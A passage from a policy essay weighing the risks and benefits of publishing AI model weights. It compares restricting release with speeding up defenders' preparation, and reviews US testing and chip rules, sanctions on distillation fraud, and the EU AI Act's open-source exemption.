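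This is evidence that attackers find open models useful. It doesn't show how many attacks there would have been without them, since some attackers might have bought resold access to a closed model instead. We also can't conclude much from the rise having followed K3's release in July, because K3 is expensive to run and cheaper open models were already available.

To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used and which steps of the attack it helped with. They could then repeat those steps with the best open model from a year earlier and with the public versions of closed models. If these models failed where the attacker's model had succeeded, its release probably made a difference.

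### Benefits of open weights

Marginal benefit should be assessed in the same way as marginal risk. Researchers need weights for much of their work on how models function and how to make them safer. When closed developers withdraw old models, nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Kapoor and colleagues add that hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own computers without sending confidential records to another company, and that users can choose how the model should behave.

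Some of these benefits are smaller than they appear. Without the training data, researchers often can't tell where a model's bias came from. Kapoor and colleagues also hope that open models will lead to more variety, so that one flaw does not affect thousands of services at once. But many open models descend from a few popular ones and may share their flaws.

Open weights help small companies compete because they save the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours to train, or about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and today's largest models cost far more. However, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, claims that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment at the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this claim. If Ball is right, people who want AI to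 advance more slowly might see the reduced investment as a benefit.

Truth on the Market also argues that a mix of open and closed models lets defensive tools spread widely. If the wait is four months and defenders need six months to prepare, withholding the weights leaves 2.9 months of exposure. Publishing them would reduce that exposure only if access to the model let defenders finish preparing in under 2.9 months. With a 12-month wait, they would have to finish in under 1.3 months.

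Few defences are likely to speed up that much, especially since a developer can give defenders access to a hosted model without publishing the weights. But hosted access is less dependable for foreigners, as the Fable order showed.

Safeguards can also spread with a model. If a developer removes material on biological weapons from a model's training data and releases the weights, models built on it will inherit the gap in its knowledge. This protects against accidents and casual misuse, but a determined attacker will look for an open model without the gap.

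An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that if American companies stopped publishing weights, most governments, universities and start-ups would build on Chinese open models because they can't build frontier models themselves, and China's progress might not slow at all. This extends the marginal-risk argument to withholding weights, and it is open to the same objections. It is persuasive only if Chinese developers would publish equally good models without learning from American ones.

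### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner argued in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that governments should expect dangerous capabilities to spread. Reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, so restrictions that work at first become harder to maintain. She called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wanted governments to use it to strengthen society's defences.

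The case for restriction starts from the fact that a release is permanent. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept this but also value the research and access that open models allow, and they look for a path between fully open and fully closed. One option would be to offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights after defenders had used it to find and fix problems. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after the model's launch, which was far too soon for most repairs to be finished.

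We can use the exposure formula to compare the two approaches. If the developer withholds its weights, and an equally capable open model arrives after four months on average while defenders need six, the formula gives 2.9 months of exposure.

| Change | Exposure that remains, defenders need 6 months | Exposure that remains, defenders need 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 months | 20.0 months |
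| Restrictions triple the average wait to 12 months | 1.3 months | 13.6 months |
| Defenders halve the time they need | 0.9 months | 8.2 months |

In both cases, halving the preparation time does more good than tripling the wait. Faster preparation also helps whether followers copy or invent independently, whereas a restriction on copying could triple the wait for followers who copy but would barely affect it for those who invent independently. Even if Toner's critics are right that distillation is the main cause of the short lag, preparation would still be worthwhile.

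But defenders may be unable to halve their preparation time for some dangers. A software company can release a patch in days, though its customers may then take months to install it. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer, and more money shortens that only up to a point. Where defenders can't move faster, restricting copying and publishing is the main way left to reduce exposure, and even a few months' delay may be valuable.

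In hacking, the best open models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a developer tells defenders as soon as its closed model shows a new hacking skill, they have about half a year to prepare before an open model can do the same.

### Which route each rule acts on

Governments have proposed or adopted several rules that bear on open weights, and most affect only one or two of the ways capabilities spread.

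| Rule or proposal | What it acts on | What it does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order and testing framework, June and August 2026 | Timing of closed American releases | American open models, and foreign models |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Use and distillation of two hosted models | Published methods and weights, and other models |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Compute for research, for training student models and for running open models | Chips that Chinese companies already own |
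| Sanctions for fraud, proposed | Distillation through fraudulent accounts | Independent research, and distillation of open models |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Conditions for offering models in Europe | Use and publication elsewhere |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of June 2, asks agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

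Much of the order concerns preparation in Toner's sense. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Thirty days is a small part of six months of preparation, but partners with early access would gain more time before the public release.

The order doesn't mention open weights. When the White House showed companies the testing framework on August 4, people familiar with it said it would not apply to open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that developers would submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and that open models might face review later if their capabilities rose sharply. At the same meeting, officials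 told companies they were considering extending review to open models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*.

The exemption has some logic because open models trail closed ones, so a dangerous skill will probably appear first in a closed model, where the government can study it. But if the framework covered every model above a certain level of skill, weaker open models would escape review even without an exemption. The exemption would then affect only open models that had become dangerous, and these need review most because nobody can repair every copy after release. An August article in Tech Policy Press took a similar view, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers should still have to reduce the risks.

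Outsiders can't check the details of the White House framework because it hasn't been published. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that it was unclear which models it covered. This makes it hard for a company planning an open release to prepare, since it hasn't seen the threshold.

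The order that shut down Fable and Mythos was an export control that treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights.

Chips are one of the remaining chokepoints. Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, among other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips will go on to China.

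This rule is aimed at independent invention, which restrictions on distillation don't limit. A Chinese developer that has been renting chips in Malaysia may have to run fewer experiments of its own. It will also have less computing power for training student models and for serving open models to customers, so the rule may slow copying as well as invention. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on the gap between American and Chinese models. The effect may be small if Chinese developers have enough chips at home or can smuggle them in.

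Sanctions could target distillation more directly. Treasury Secretary Bessent's threat in July came during a wider argument about restricting Chinese open models. A September article in Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits. Fedasiuk proposes a narrower approach, in which the United States would sanction Chinese laboratories for large-scale fraud, such as the alleged use of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, but leave distillation itself legal. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading companies while harming everyone else.

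Basing the sanctions on fraud is sensible because the government can prove fraud from account records without showing what a student model learned. But the sanctions would not delay open models much if distillation contributes as little to the strongest ones as Fedasiuk believes. They would punish misconduct, and the government should not count on them to give defenders more time.

China might retaliate. Its Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures when it rejected the American advisory on distillation in September. If these included limits on what Chinese developers may publish, American companies would lose models they already build on, and new open models would appear less often. This could reduce the supply of open weights more than any American rule on releasing them.

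Any American rule requiring permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that a licensing system include free speech protections either way.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about its design and use, is exempt from some of the technical documentation that closed developers must provide. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or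 not the weights are open.

Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would exceed the limit after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on about that many, so K3 is probably over the limit. Even if K3 is under the limit, its licence might not qualify because of the conditions for large businesses.

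The European rule exempts small open models and covers large ones, whereas the American framework, as described in August, exempts American open models even at the frontier. Compute is a crude measure of danger, especially for distilled models, because a small student model can learn a dangerous skill from a large teacher while staying far below 10²⁵ operations. Regulators would catch more such models if they also tested for the skill, particularly before a developer published the weights.
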